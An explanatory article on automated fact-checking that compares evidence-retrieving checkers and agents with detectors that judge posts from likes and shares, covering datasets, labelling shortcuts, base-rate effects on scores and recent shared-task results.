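# Automated fact-checking and the reliability of social-media signals

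## What automated fact-checkers do and what social signals are

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim, news article or social-media post is true, with little or no human help. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact, an American website that rates political statements, do this manually by tracing the sources behind a claim and comparing them. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, noted that checking one claim can take a professional several hours or days.

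Researchers have tried to speed this up in two quite different ways. An evidence-based checker retrieves documents and decides whether they support or refute a claim. A social-signal detector predicts whether a post is false from the way people have reacted to it: how many liked it, how it spread, which accounts passed it on. Either kind of system can end in the same one-word verdict, so a user who sees only the verdict could easily mistake one for the other. (Community Notes, on the platform X, relies instead on ratings that users give to proposed corrections.)

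### Misinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it, though usage varies. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay and colleagues, 2023) asked 150 academic experts to pick a definition. 43% chose "false and misleading information", and another 30% chose the same phrase with "spread unintentionally" added. Disinformation usually means deliberate misinformation. Some writers define "fake news" even more narrowly. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (Shu, Sliva and colleagues) reserves the term for news articles that are intentionally and verifiably false.

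Software has no good way to judge intent. Cui and Lee (2020) did not distinguish falsehoods by intent in *CoAID*, a collection of claims and articles about COVID-19, because they thought it virtually impossible to determine intent by computation. Most work on detection also ignores intent in practice, even where the papers say "fake news".

Misleading articles are harder to classify. An article can quote a real statistic and draw a false conclusion from it, but most detectors choose between only two labels. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) notes that labels such as "real" and "fake" don't fit partly correct content well.

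### Looking up the evidence, or predicting from the reaction

In a 2020 presidential debate, Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had brought back none. PolitiFact checked this by hand against employment figures and found a gain of about 450,000 under Trump before the pandemic, and 916,000 under Obama and Biden counting from the recovery after the Great Recession. An evidence-based checker tries to automate this process by picking out a claim worth checking, retrieving relevant documents and comparing the claim with them. Some systems also write a justification.

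Even then, the verdict depends on the documents used. Most such systems treat a source like Wikipedia as trustworthy and, as Guo and colleagues put it, treat veracity as coherence with the evidence. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", since the system often has not assessed whether the evidence is reliable. If the encyclopedia is out of date, the checker may refute a true claim. But if the system shows its evidence, a reader can check the document and dispute the verdict.

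A social-signal detector instead uses people's engagements with an article. The survey by Shu and colleagues defines an engagement as a triple (u, p, t), meaning that account u spread the article with post p at time t. (More loosely, an engagement is any recorded reaction to a post, such as a like, share, reply or comment.) The task is to learn a function F that takes E, the set of all engagements with one article, and returns 1 if the article is fake and 0 if it is not. Researchers adjust F until its outputs match, as well as possible, the labels that somebody has already given to past articles. They then apply it to new articles.

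If posts are treated only as acts of sharing, nothing in E describes the events the article is about. Suppose one article reports that garlic prevents infection with the coronavirus, another reports that it does not, and the same accounts share both in the same order and at the same intervals. A detector that uses only those engagements must give both articles the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them. Real detectors often also use the article's text, which allows them to distinguish the two, but wording is a weak guide to truth. A system that relies on surface patterns will miss well-presented false claims.

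The prediction can still be useful. If accounts that shared false stories last year keep sharing them, their interest in a new story is evidence that the story is false, and a detector may be right quite often. The detector forecasts the label a fact-checker would assign, and its forecasts become less reliable as the accounts' sharing habits change. It also has difficulty with brand-new posts, because nobody has reacted to them yet.

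An automated fact-checker can also use social signals, such as likes and reposts, to decide which posts to check first, and still base its verdicts on evidence. Ranking posts this way makes sense because popularity is a reasonable guide to how much a mistake would matter.

### Amount, shape and identity

*FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) gathers platform records for every article in its collection: the tweets that shared it; the likes, reposts and replies to those tweets; the times of those reactions; and the profiles, recent posts and follower links of the accounts involved. These records support three signals.

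The simplest social signal is the amount of engagement, measured by the number of likes, shares, replies or comments, or by a ratio between them. Readers can see much of this because platforms usually show the counts under the post.

The shape of spread is how those reactions are arranged. The reposts that grow from one original post form a tree, called a cascade. Its depth is the number of steps from the original to the most distant repost, and its breadth is the largest number of reposts at any one step. Five hundred reposts could all come directly from the original, which gives a depth of one, or could pass along a chain of many small groups. The shape also includes timing, since the same number of reposts can arrive within an hour or over a month. Researchers sometimes have to infer the tree. A common method is to draw a link from one account to another if the second follows the first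 and posted about the story later.

The remaining signal is the identity of the accounts that engage with a post. A detector might use general traits, such as an account's age, its number of followers, whether the platform has verified it, or the average of such traits over everyone who shared the post. It might also use the history of particular accounts, such as the fact that 300 of the 500 people who reposted a story also reposted another story that fact-checkers rated false. Follower links show which of these accounts are connected, so a detector can use them as information about identity as well as shape.

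Comments fit this scheme only partly. Their number is an amount, their position in a thread is part of the shape, and their authors have identities, but they also contain words. A reply such as "this is false, here is the original photo" is closer to testimony than to a like, and a detector that processes such replies has information that the counts lack.

Findings about one social signal may not apply to another. If false stories were found to spread through deeper cascades, for example, that would not show that a post with many likes is likely to be false. Success with account histories would not show that like counts are useful, either.

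### Where the labels come from

Training and testing both require posts that someone has already labelled true or false. The most direct source of these labels is a professional fact-checker's verdict. One of FakeNewsNet's two datasets, PolitiFact, covers politics and takes its labels from that site's journalists and experts. Researchers can also collect verdicts in bulk. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) took 81 false claims about cancer from the Google Fact Check API, which provides ratings from independent fact-checking organisations.

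Fact-checkers mostly write about things that look wrong, so confirmed true stories are scarce. Some datasets fill the gap by rating a publisher and applying that rating to all its articles. GossipCop, the entertainment half of FakeNewsNet, takes its false stories from a site of the same name that scored celebrity news from 0 to 10, with anything under 5 counting as fake. Its true stories come from the entertainment outlet E! Online, where Shu and colleagues treated every article as real. CoAID similarly takes its false articles from fact-checking sites and its true ones from nine outlets that Cui and Lee considered reliable, including the World Health Organization and the Mayo Clinic.

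Researchers who study sharing often take the same shortcut, counting a post as misinformation if it links to a site on a list of unreliable sources. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, object that this overlooks posts without such a link and assumes that everything an unreliable source publishes is untrue.

Other labels belong to a whole event or story. Ma, Gao and Wong (2017) labelled Twitter15 and Twitter16 this way in *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning*. They took the verdict on each event from rumour-debunking websites and applied it to the tweets about that event. They reversed the label where a tweet denied the rumour, so a tweet that rejects a false rumour counts as true. They also kept only popular tweets, and the smallest cascade in Twitter15 has 55 posts.

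Journalists labelled PHEME, a set of Twitter conversations about nine news events. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. The journalists followed the events as they happened. Once the facts had settled, they went back over the tweets, grouped them into stories, and marked each story as true, false or still unverified. The first version had 330 rumour conversations. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) extended the set to 2,402 rumour conversations, alongside 4,023 that were not rumours. Because each verdict applies to a whole story, one verdict can label many conversations. A single story, about a secret Prince concert in Toronto, supplies 222 of the 638 false conversations.

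In these last three datasets, "rumour" means a story that was unverified while it circulated, and many rumours prove true. Separating rumours from other posts is therefore different from separating false posts from true ones, though papers on "rumour detection" do not always distinguish the two tasks.

| Dataset | What it contains | Labelled items | Share labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (FakeNewsNet) | Political news articles and the tweets that shared them | 1,056 | 41% |
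| GossipCop (FakeNewsNet) | Celebrity news articles and the tweets that shared them | 22,140 | 24% |
| Twitter15 | Tweets with their reposts and replies, in four classes: true, false, unverified, not a rumour | 1,490 | 25% |
| Twitter16 | The same design as Twitter15 | 818 | 25% |
| PHEME (extended) | Rumour conversations from nine news events | 2,402 | 27% |
| CoAID | COVID-19 news articles with tweets and replies; short claims come separately | 3,769 | 5% |

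These datasets have faults that affect what a good score on them means. One is that, judging by the last column, false items are probably much more common in most of them than in an ordinary feed.

### Scores and the base rate

To test a detector, researchers run it on labelled posts that it wasn't trained on and count four outcomes. The terms can be confusing because "positive" here means that the detector flagged a post as false. A true positive (TP) is a false post that the detector flags. A false positive (FP) is a true post that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a false post that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is a true post that it leaves alone.

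Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of false posts that the detector catches. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. With more than two classes, researchers often calculate F1 for each class and average the results. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) and measures the correlation between the detector's decisions and the labels. It is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one no better than chance, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

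The possible gap between these scores depends on the base rate, which is the share of posts that are false. If 1% of 1,000,000 posts are false, a detector that is right on 95% of the false posts and 95% of the true ones will flag 9,500 of the 10,000 false posts. It will also flag 5% of the 990,000 true posts, or 49,500. Only about 16% of its 59,000 flags will be correct.

| Measure | Formula | 1% of posts false | 50% of posts false |
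|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all posts | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 16% | 95% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% | 95% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| MCC | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.38 | 0.90 |

The detector and its accuracy are the same in both columns, and only the mix of posts has changed. When 1% of posts are false, a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, better than the detector, but would catch no false posts.

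The 1% is an illustration, and the real figure depends heavily on what counts as false. The Pulitzer Center cites a 2020 paper estimating that fabricated news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. That is a share of what people consume, not of posts, but if 0.15% of posts were false, fewer than 3% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Whether 16% is good enough depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. If it removes or labels them all, it will make about five mistakes for each correct decision, which is too many. If it sends them to human fact-checkers, roughly one in six of the posts they check will be false, compared with one in a hundred in a random sample.

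## How systems check a claim against evidence

In November 2020 Morgan Griffith, a Republican congressman from Virginia, claimed that the United States had reduced greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. This short claim, which is harder to judge than it looks, is now in AVeriTeC (Automated Verification of Textual Claims), a dataset that pairs several thousand real statements with evidence from the web.

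An evidence-based checker typically handles a claim in five steps. It decides whether the claim is worth checking, looks for an earlier fact-check, retrieves further evidence, reaches a verdict and writes an explanation. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the usual order for CheckThat!, a yearly competition for fact-checking software.

### Choosing a claim and looking for an earlier check

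People make far more claims than anyone can check, so a classifier or language model first scores each sentence for "check-worthiness". Griffith's sentence should score well, unlike "we should all care more about the planet", because it makes a factual claim that can be tested against emissions records.

Social signals such as share counts can also determine the order in which claims are checked, and claims that hardly spread may never be checked. The choice of which claims to check also affects the test data, because AVeriTeC takes its claims from published fact-checking articles. In its 2025 test set, which Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, 72% of the claims are labelled "refuted", as one would expect when fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look wrong.

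The next step is to look for an earlier fact-check, since the same false claims keep returning in new words. Exact word matching would miss many of these. Software therefore turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares the embedding **a** of the new claim with the embedding **b** of each stored fact-check, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

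cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

A value near 1 means the texts are closely related, but a person or a model still has to decide whether the best match covers the same claim. For example, a fact-check of Griffith's exact sentence from 2010 would rest on older figures, and "American emissions fell faster than Europe's" is a different claim. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) was a competition on this step, including cases where the post and the fact-check are in different languages.

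Models can rate a claim much more accurately when they are given an existing fact-check of it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. Standard models working from memory had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings) of about 0.1 to 0.3, and built-in web search helped only moderately. When the researchers gave the models the most similar summaries from a database of 24,451 PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model mainly had to recognise the right summary and copy the rating, which it can't do for a new claim that has no summary. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores without help are out of date.

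### Retrieving evidence

If nobody has checked the claim before, the system needs to find evidence itself. For Griffith's claim, AVeriTeC's annotators wrote three questions and answered them from the web. They found that American greenhouse emissions were 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, a fall of 12%. They also found an estimate that emissions rose by 3.4% in 2018 after three years of decline. (That last figure covers only carbon dioxide, so even the annotators' evidence does not quite compare like with like.)

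Software usually searches for evidence with a sparse or a dense method. A sparse method such as BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for passage length. A dense method compares embeddings, so it can find a passage about "carbon output" when the query mentions "emissions". Many systems combine the two ranked lists. One common formula gives a passage 1/(60 + r) points for rank r in each list and adds the points together. A passage ranked third on both lists gets 0.0317, slightly more than one ranked first on one list and tenth on the other (0.0307). A slower model may then compare each of the top passages with the claim and reorder them.

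The amount of evidence a search finds depends heavily on the query. On 20 AVeriTeC claims, Akhtar and colleagues found complete evidence for six when they searched for the claim itself, nine when they used questions written by a language model, and 16 when they used questions written by the annotators. They found it for 19 with the much longer list of queries used to build the competition's document collection, but the organisers had based some of those queries on the annotators' answers. Nobody has those answers for a new claim, so searching the competition's collection is easier than searching the open web.

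Posts can also be evidence, and Reddit was among the most common sites in the 2025 collection, along with Wikipedia, the BBC and the National Library of Medicine. A post can be good evidence that somebody said something on a certain date, or that a photograph was already circulating. It is much weaker evidence that what it says is true, and like counts shown beside it may also sway a language model. In one CheckThat! 2026 task, the system must find a scientific study that a post mentions without linking to it.

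### Reaching a verdict and explaining it

A language model then takes the claim and the selected passages as input and assigns a label. AVeriTeC has four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The annotators gave Griffith's claim the last label, presumably because emissions had fallen over the decade but had recently risen. Another annotator might reasonably have called it supported.

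Some earlier systems judged each passage separately and then combined the results. That works badly for Griffith's claim, since no single passage settles it. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that every system in the competition gave the model all its evidence at once. CheckThat! 2026 takes another approach to claims about numbers and dates: the organisers supply 20 lines of reasoning for each claim, all written by a language model, and entrants train a second model to pick the best ones and take the verdict from them.

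A good explanation of the verdict on Griffith's claim would give the three figures with their sources and say that the fall was real but had partly reversed. AI note writers, which draft Community Notes, have to do this in a few sentences. In 2026, CheckThat! added a task in which systems write a full article from a supplied claim, verdict and set of evidence documents. The task scores whether the text follows from an expert's article, whether each citation supports its sentence, and how much of the evidence the article cites. In earlier tests by some of the organisers, language models wrote considerably worse articles than experts did, especially at building a coherent argument from the evidence. One entry, *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), divides the work among several agents and checks citations by testing whether the cited text implies the sentence.

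A system can also summarize the evidence and leave the verdict to people. Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, had 200 online workers rate statements from a set of 120 that PolitiFact had checked. Half the workers saw full web pages and half saw summaries by a small language model. In both groups, 31% of individual ratings matched PolitiFact's six-point rating, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing. The summaries saved time without measurably reducing accuracy, although accuracy was low even with full pages.

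### Agents that choose their own searches

In a traditional pipeline, programmers fix the order of the steps in advance. An agent is a language model that chooses each step based on what it has found so far. For Griffith's claim, it might search for emissions by year, open a government table and reach a provisional verdict of "supported". If the table ended in 2017, the agent could search again for 2018, find the rise and revise the verdict. A pipeline that searched only once might miss the 2018 figure.

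In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way. At each turn the model writes its reasoning, then runs a search, visits a page or stops with a verdict. It can make up to 30 searches and visits. The surrounding software removes pages published after the claim and blocks fact-checking sites, so the model can't simply look up a professional verdict.

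The model was first trained to imitate 4,361 successful investigations by another model, after GPT-5.1 had reviewed the steps and corrected some of them. It then practised on 7,483 claims it did not yet always get right. It earned 1 point for a correct verdict, up to 0.15 for economical searching and 0.05 for well-formed output. Only runs with more than three searches or visits could earn the bonus for economical searching, so the model gained nothing by answering early.

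Wang and colleagues tested OpenFC on six benchmarks. It was trained on claims from the training sets of three of them, and the table shows average accuracy separately for those three and the other three.

| System | AVeriTeC, SciFact and QuanTemp++ (OpenFC trained on these) | ClaimPlus, Climate-FEVER and HealthFC (new to OpenFC) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, before training | 58.8% | 42.4% |
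| GPT-5.4 without search | 58.9% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with search | 73.8% | 56.1% |
| OpenFC | 84.1% | 56.7% |

OpenFC scored 70.4% across all six benchmarks and GPT-5.4 with search scored 65.0%, but nearly all of that lead comes from the three benchmarks OpenFC had trained on. The two systems are about level on the other three. The comparison is also rough because GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's own search tool, which was not subject to the filters that Wang and colleagues had built. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

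Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on AVeriTeC from 53% to 77%. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 61%. On HealthFC, a health benchmark, search lowered the model's accuracy from 61% to 56%.

More searching does not necessarily produce better verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) compared a single search with several multi-step methods on 293 claims, using a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. When the systems had to search full document collections, one of the multi-step methods, an agent, made roughly eight to eleven model calls per claim, against about one for the single search, but brought no clear gain. The agent scored 42% on AVeriTeC, against 36% for the single search, but it scored lower on one of the two Wikipedia datasets, and rerunning the single search changed its scores by up to five points.

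The agent struggled partly because it repeated itself. With small evidence collections, about half of its investigations of Wikipedia claims ended because it repeated an earlier action. Training seems to help. In OpenFC, the second training stage cut exact repeats from 8.3% of searches and visits to 0.2% on one benchmark, and average accuracy rose by almost 13 points with slightly fewer searches. The result from Pavlíček and colleagues may therefore apply mainly to small models without special training.

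Some practitioners are far more enthusiastic. Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, ran his new agent overnight on 82 photos collected from X. One supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent identified the copies on the shelf behind them as the Xbox edition, which did not come out until June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. Many of the other checks relied on older fact-checks of the same or similar photos, and several cited posts on X to show where an image had appeared. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) called the results brilliant and predicted that by mid-2027 every fact-checker would be supervising a largely automated process, though he wrote that the output needs human validation. His account shows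 what an agent can find, but he gave no error rate.

### Scores in recent competitions

AVeriTeC counts a correct verdict only if the system also found suitable evidence. In the 2025 round, a language model split the annotators' evidence into separate facts and calculated what share of them the system's evidence supported. The verdict could count only if that share was above 0.5. If the annotators' evidence on Griffith's claim amounts to three facts, a system with the correct verdict would need evidence for at least two of them to score.

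Most entrants in the first round used large commercial models (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). The 2025 round required open models that could run on one graphics card and take no more than a minute per claim on average. Seven teams entered, and the winner, CTU AIC, scored 33.2% on 1,000 claims from 2024. The score was low partly because the scoring was strict. People who rated a sample of the retrieved evidence found almost 80% of it mostly or very relevant to the claim, but about 18% covered none of the annotators' evidence. Some systems probably found good sources that the annotators hadn't used and got no credit for them.

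The 2026 round, AVerImaTeC, used claims that combine an image with text. The winning team, HUMANE, scored 54.6% on 352 claims, compared with 11.4% for the organisers' baseline. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier 33%, because the 2026 round allowed commercial models and lowered the evidence threshold to 0.3. Automatic scores for evidence agreed only loosely with human ratings (a correlation of about 0.3).

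*VeriTaS* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on newer claims from the first quarter of 2026. Claims involving video were the hardest for almost all the models. GPT-5.2 also did noticeably worse on non-English claims.

A system that ranks high in one competition may not do as well on other subjects. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested CTU AIC's system and SANCTUARY, another leading entry from 2025, on four datasets. On AVeriTeC, CTU AIC scored 0.54 and SANCTUARY 0.22 by the official AVeriTeC score. On scientific claims, SANCTUARY's verdicts were more accurate, at 70% against CTU AIC's 57%. SANCTUARY's macro F1 was 0.70 on those claims but about 0.31 on social-media posts about climate.

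### Missing, late and misleading evidence

In two studies, checkers were less accurate when they had to find their own evidence. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with the annotators' evidence, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. Pavlíček and colleagues first gave their system small collections of the annotators' evidence and then made it search full collections. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% and from 74% to 57% on the two Wikipedia datasets, and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The AVeriTeC drop is partly due to a change of format, from short written answers to raw web pages, but much of the evidence was also missing. The archive held every page the annotators had cited for only 39 of 99 claims, and a single search gave the model all of those pages for only six.

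A page on the list is also useless if the software can't extract its text. In the AVerImaTeC test collection, the organisers' software extracted text from only 64% of the pages it found through text searches. Login screens blocked some of the others. HUMANE used a better tool on the same addresses and got 24% more text about the written part of the claims.

Reliable evidence about breaking news may not exist yet. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) notes that most fact-checking systems then label the claim unverifiable. A model's memory is little help with recent news. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of questions correctly with web search and 13% without it. These were ordinary questions, not claims to check, but a fact-checking system faces the same gap. Some claims that seem new repeat old ones, as Caulfield's photos did, and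 *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) questions whether claims published after a model's training are new to it.

A system can make more mistakes when it finds related but inconclusive evidence than when it finds none. The two Wikipedia datasets include 65 claims whose correct label is "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues' system got 49 of them right with the small collections, which often held nothing on the subject. With all of Wikipedia, it found pages on the subject that did not settle the claim, and it got only 14 right. In 48 of the 51 errors, it labelled the claim supported or refuted.

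Usmanova and colleagues similarly found that adding retrieved passages made language models less accurate on climate posts. A classifier given only the wording of the post did best, at 62%. It had probably learned which phrases tend to go with each label in that dataset, and this would not help much on other data.

DeVerna and colleagues also found that the sites cited by search-enabled models leaned strongly liberal. They measured each site's leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared it on Twitter, which is itself a social signal. This measure describes a site's audience and does not show that the site is inaccurate.

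### Claims with no clear verdict

Griffith's claim is the kind that systems handle worst. In the 2025 AVeriTeC round, no system scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". HUMANE, the 2026 winner, scored zero on "not enough evidence" claims and 0.29 on "conflicting evidence" claims, though the test set had few of either.

Systems tend to give a definite answer even when the evidence is insufficient. In the 2025 human evaluation, raters read the evidence the systems had retrieved and chose their own verdicts. Where the raters found the evidence insufficient, the systems had said so only 24% of the time and had answered "supported" or "refuted" 70% of the time. The scoring may encourage this, because when nearly three quarters of the claims are refuted, a system that leans towards "refuted" will usually score higher.

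Some systems are too cautious instead. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence for 215 claims that annotators had marked supported or refuted. Depending on the model, between 8% and 38% of these claims received the verdict "not enough information". Some of the caution came from rules meant to prevent unfounded verdicts. One rule in their main system required an extra review of claims that report what someone said. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered this rule by mistake because the system treated "states" as a verb, and the review then withheld a correct verdict.

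### Explanations that do not match the verdict

A model's explanation is useful for checking its verdict only if the verdict follows from the explanation. One claim in Pavlíček and colleagues' test was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The system retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

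The researchers found 27 cases, across eight of the ten models, in which a model's verdict contradicted its own assessment of every passage it was confident about. In 19 of these cases, the assessment supported the correct label. When the main model received the same claims and evidence a second time, it changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims. Someone reading the explanation from a single run cannot tell that the verdict changed in another.

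These contradictions are easier to detect than a verdict that the model reaches from memory but explains by citing pages it retrieved. On the scientific claims in SciFact, GPT-5.4 scored 79% both with and without search, so it could probably have reached most of its correct verdicts without the retrieved pages. One way to test for this is to remove the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) applies this test over several rounds.

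## How systems judge a post by who likes and shares it

Tacchini, Ballarin and colleagues (2017), in *Some Like it Hoax*, sorted Facebook posts into hoaxes and non-hoaxes using only the list of accounts that had liked each post. Their software was right more than 99% of the time.

The figure is less surprising given how the posts were labeled. The dataset had 15,500 posts from 32 Italian-language pages, 18 about science and 14 promoting conspiracy theories. Every post from a conspiracy page counted as a hoax and every post from a science page as a non-hoax, so 57.6% of the posts were labeled hoaxes. Anyone who knew which page published each post could therefore have scored 100% without using likes.

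### Learning from likes

The researchers tried two methods. The first, logistic regression, gives each account a weight, w. To judge a post, the software adds up the weights of the accounts that liked it, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

P(hoax) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σw))

Training raises the weights of accounts that liked hoaxes and lowers the weights of accounts that liked other posts. An account that liked nothing in the training data keeps a weight of zero, so its later likes have no effect.

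The other method, called harmonic, passes information back and forth between posts and accounts. Each post and each account has a score q between −1 (hoax) and 1 (non-hoax). Posts with known labels keep a score of −1 or 1, and all other posts start at 0. The software first scores each account u:

- α_u = 5.01 + the sum of the positive scores among the posts it liked
- β_u = 5 + the sum of the negative scores, with their minus signs removed
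- q_u = (α_u − β_u) / (α_u + β_u)

It then scores each unlabelled post in the same way, using the scores of the accounts that liked it and starting both totals at 5. After five rounds, it classifies a post as a hoax if the post's score is below zero.

An account that liked three known hoaxes and nothing else has an α of 5.01 and a β of 8, so its score is about −0.23. If five such accounts like a new post, the post's β rises to about 6.15 while its α stays at 5, which gives a score of −0.10 and the verdict "hoax". The verdict depends only on the sign of the score, so one like from such an account would be enough if nobody else liked the post. A post with no likes would score 0 and be classified as a non-hoax, but the researchers left such posts out.

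With 80% of the posts labelled, both methods exceeded 99% accuracy. The harmonic method did just as well with about 80 labelled posts, or 0.5% of the dataset. Two or three labelled posts per page may be enough to identify a page's regular audience, and in this dataset the page determines the label.

Tacchini and colleagues therefore also held out whole pages, so that the software had no labelled posts from the pages it was tested on. When they held out half the pages at a time, the accuracy of logistic regression fell to 72%, while that of the harmonic method stayed at 99%. Many fans of the held-out pages had presumably liked nothing on the other pages, so logistic regression had no weights for them.

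The harmonic method could still score those fans through unlabelled posts. Suppose ten people who like known hoaxes also like post X on a held-out page. X gets a negative score, which lowers the scores of other people who liked X. If those other people also liked post Y on the same page, Y gets a negative score too, even if nobody who liked Y liked a labelled post.

This result rules out the simplest explanation, that the software had memorised each page's fans. But the held-out pages were still either science pages or conspiracy pages, and the software only had to work out which kind each one was. The test could not show whether the method would recognise a false post on a science page or a true one on a conspiracy page, because every science-page post was labelled true and every conspiracy-page post was labelled false.

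The task was harder when the researchers kept only accounts that had liked both hoaxes and non-hoaxes. Logistic regression then reached 91.6% accuracy with 10% of the posts labelled, and the harmonic method did slightly worse. About a third of these accounts had liked exactly one hoax and one non-hoax, so the label of one post pointed to the wrong label for the other.

In *Automatic Online Fake News Detection Combining Content and Social Signals*, some of the same researchers (Della Vedova, Tacchini and colleagues) later made the test more realistic by putting back the posts with no likes. With 10% of the posts labelled, the harmonic method's accuracy was 96.6%. It rose to 99.1% when a text classifier was used instead for posts with fewer than three likes.

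They then built a chatbot that judged Facebook posts and tested it on 230 new ones. Of these, 180 shared false articles from an Italian fact-checker's list and 50 shared real articles from the news agency ANSA. The bot used the likes if a post had at least four and the text if it had fewer. It was right on 81.7% of the posts, but calling everything fake would have scored 78.3%. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 15 of the 50 real articles, which gives an MCC of roughly 0.5. The false items in this test had been debunked individually, so 81.7% is probably a better guide than 99% to how the method handles new posts.

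### Linking articles that share an audience

The harmonic method keeps accounts and posts in one network. A co-engagement graph leaves the accounts out and links two articles directly if the same people shared both. Wu and Hooi (2023), in *DECOR*, build one from a matrix E, which has a row for each user and a column for each article. Each entry is the number of times that user shared that article. The link weights are the entries of

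A = EᵀE

where Eᵀ is E with its rows and columns swapped.

Suppose two users shared article 1, which is known to be false, and article 3, which has no label. A third user shared article 2, which is known to be true, and also article 3. The rows of E are then (1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). To find the link between two articles, multiply their columns entry by entry and add the results:

- articles 1 and 3: (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 2
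- articles 2 and 3: (0 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 1

Article 3 has a link of weight 2 to the false article and a link of weight 1 to the true one, so a weighted vote labels it false by two to one.

The vote relies on homophily, the tendency of linked items to be alike, which here means that false articles share an audience with other false articles. In *Prompt-and-Align*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption by calculating the proportion of each user's reposts that were fake news. Among users with at least five reposts, most had proportions close to 0 or close to 1. Users with that many reposts are a minority, though. In the PolitiFact data, 148,023 users made 236,950 reposts, or about 1.6 each. Wu and Hooi dropped everyone with fewer than three reposts, which would have removed all three users in the example above.

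Some of this homophily may come from how the datasets were built. People who follow E! Online, the source of all GossipCop's true stories, will tend to share only "true" articles, whether or not they care about accuracy. As with the Facebook pages, a detector could do well by recognising an outlet's audience.

Popular articles cause another problem, because two widely shared articles will have many readers in common even if one is true and the other false. One remedy is to divide each link by the square root of the product of the two articles' totals, where an article's total is the sum of its row in A. In the example, the links of 2 and 1 become 0.41 and 0.29, so article 3 still counts as false but by a smaller margin.

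Wu and Hooi go further and ask how many shared readers one should expect. In their starting model, the number of readers that articles i and j share, C, follows a Poisson distribution. Its average is β_iβ_jp if the articles have the same label and β_iβ_jq if they don't, where the βs reflect each article's popularity and p is larger than q. The evidence that the labels match is the ratio of the two probabilities:

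LR = e^(−β_iβ_j(p − q)) × (p/q)^C

Suppose two little-read articles would share ten readers on average if their labels matched and five if not. If they actually share ten, the likelihood ratio is about 7, which favours matching labels. For a popular pair with averages of 40 and 20, the same ten shared readers give a ratio of about 0.000002, strong evidence against a match. DECOR replaces this fixed formula with a small neural network that learns from the data how much to weaken each link.

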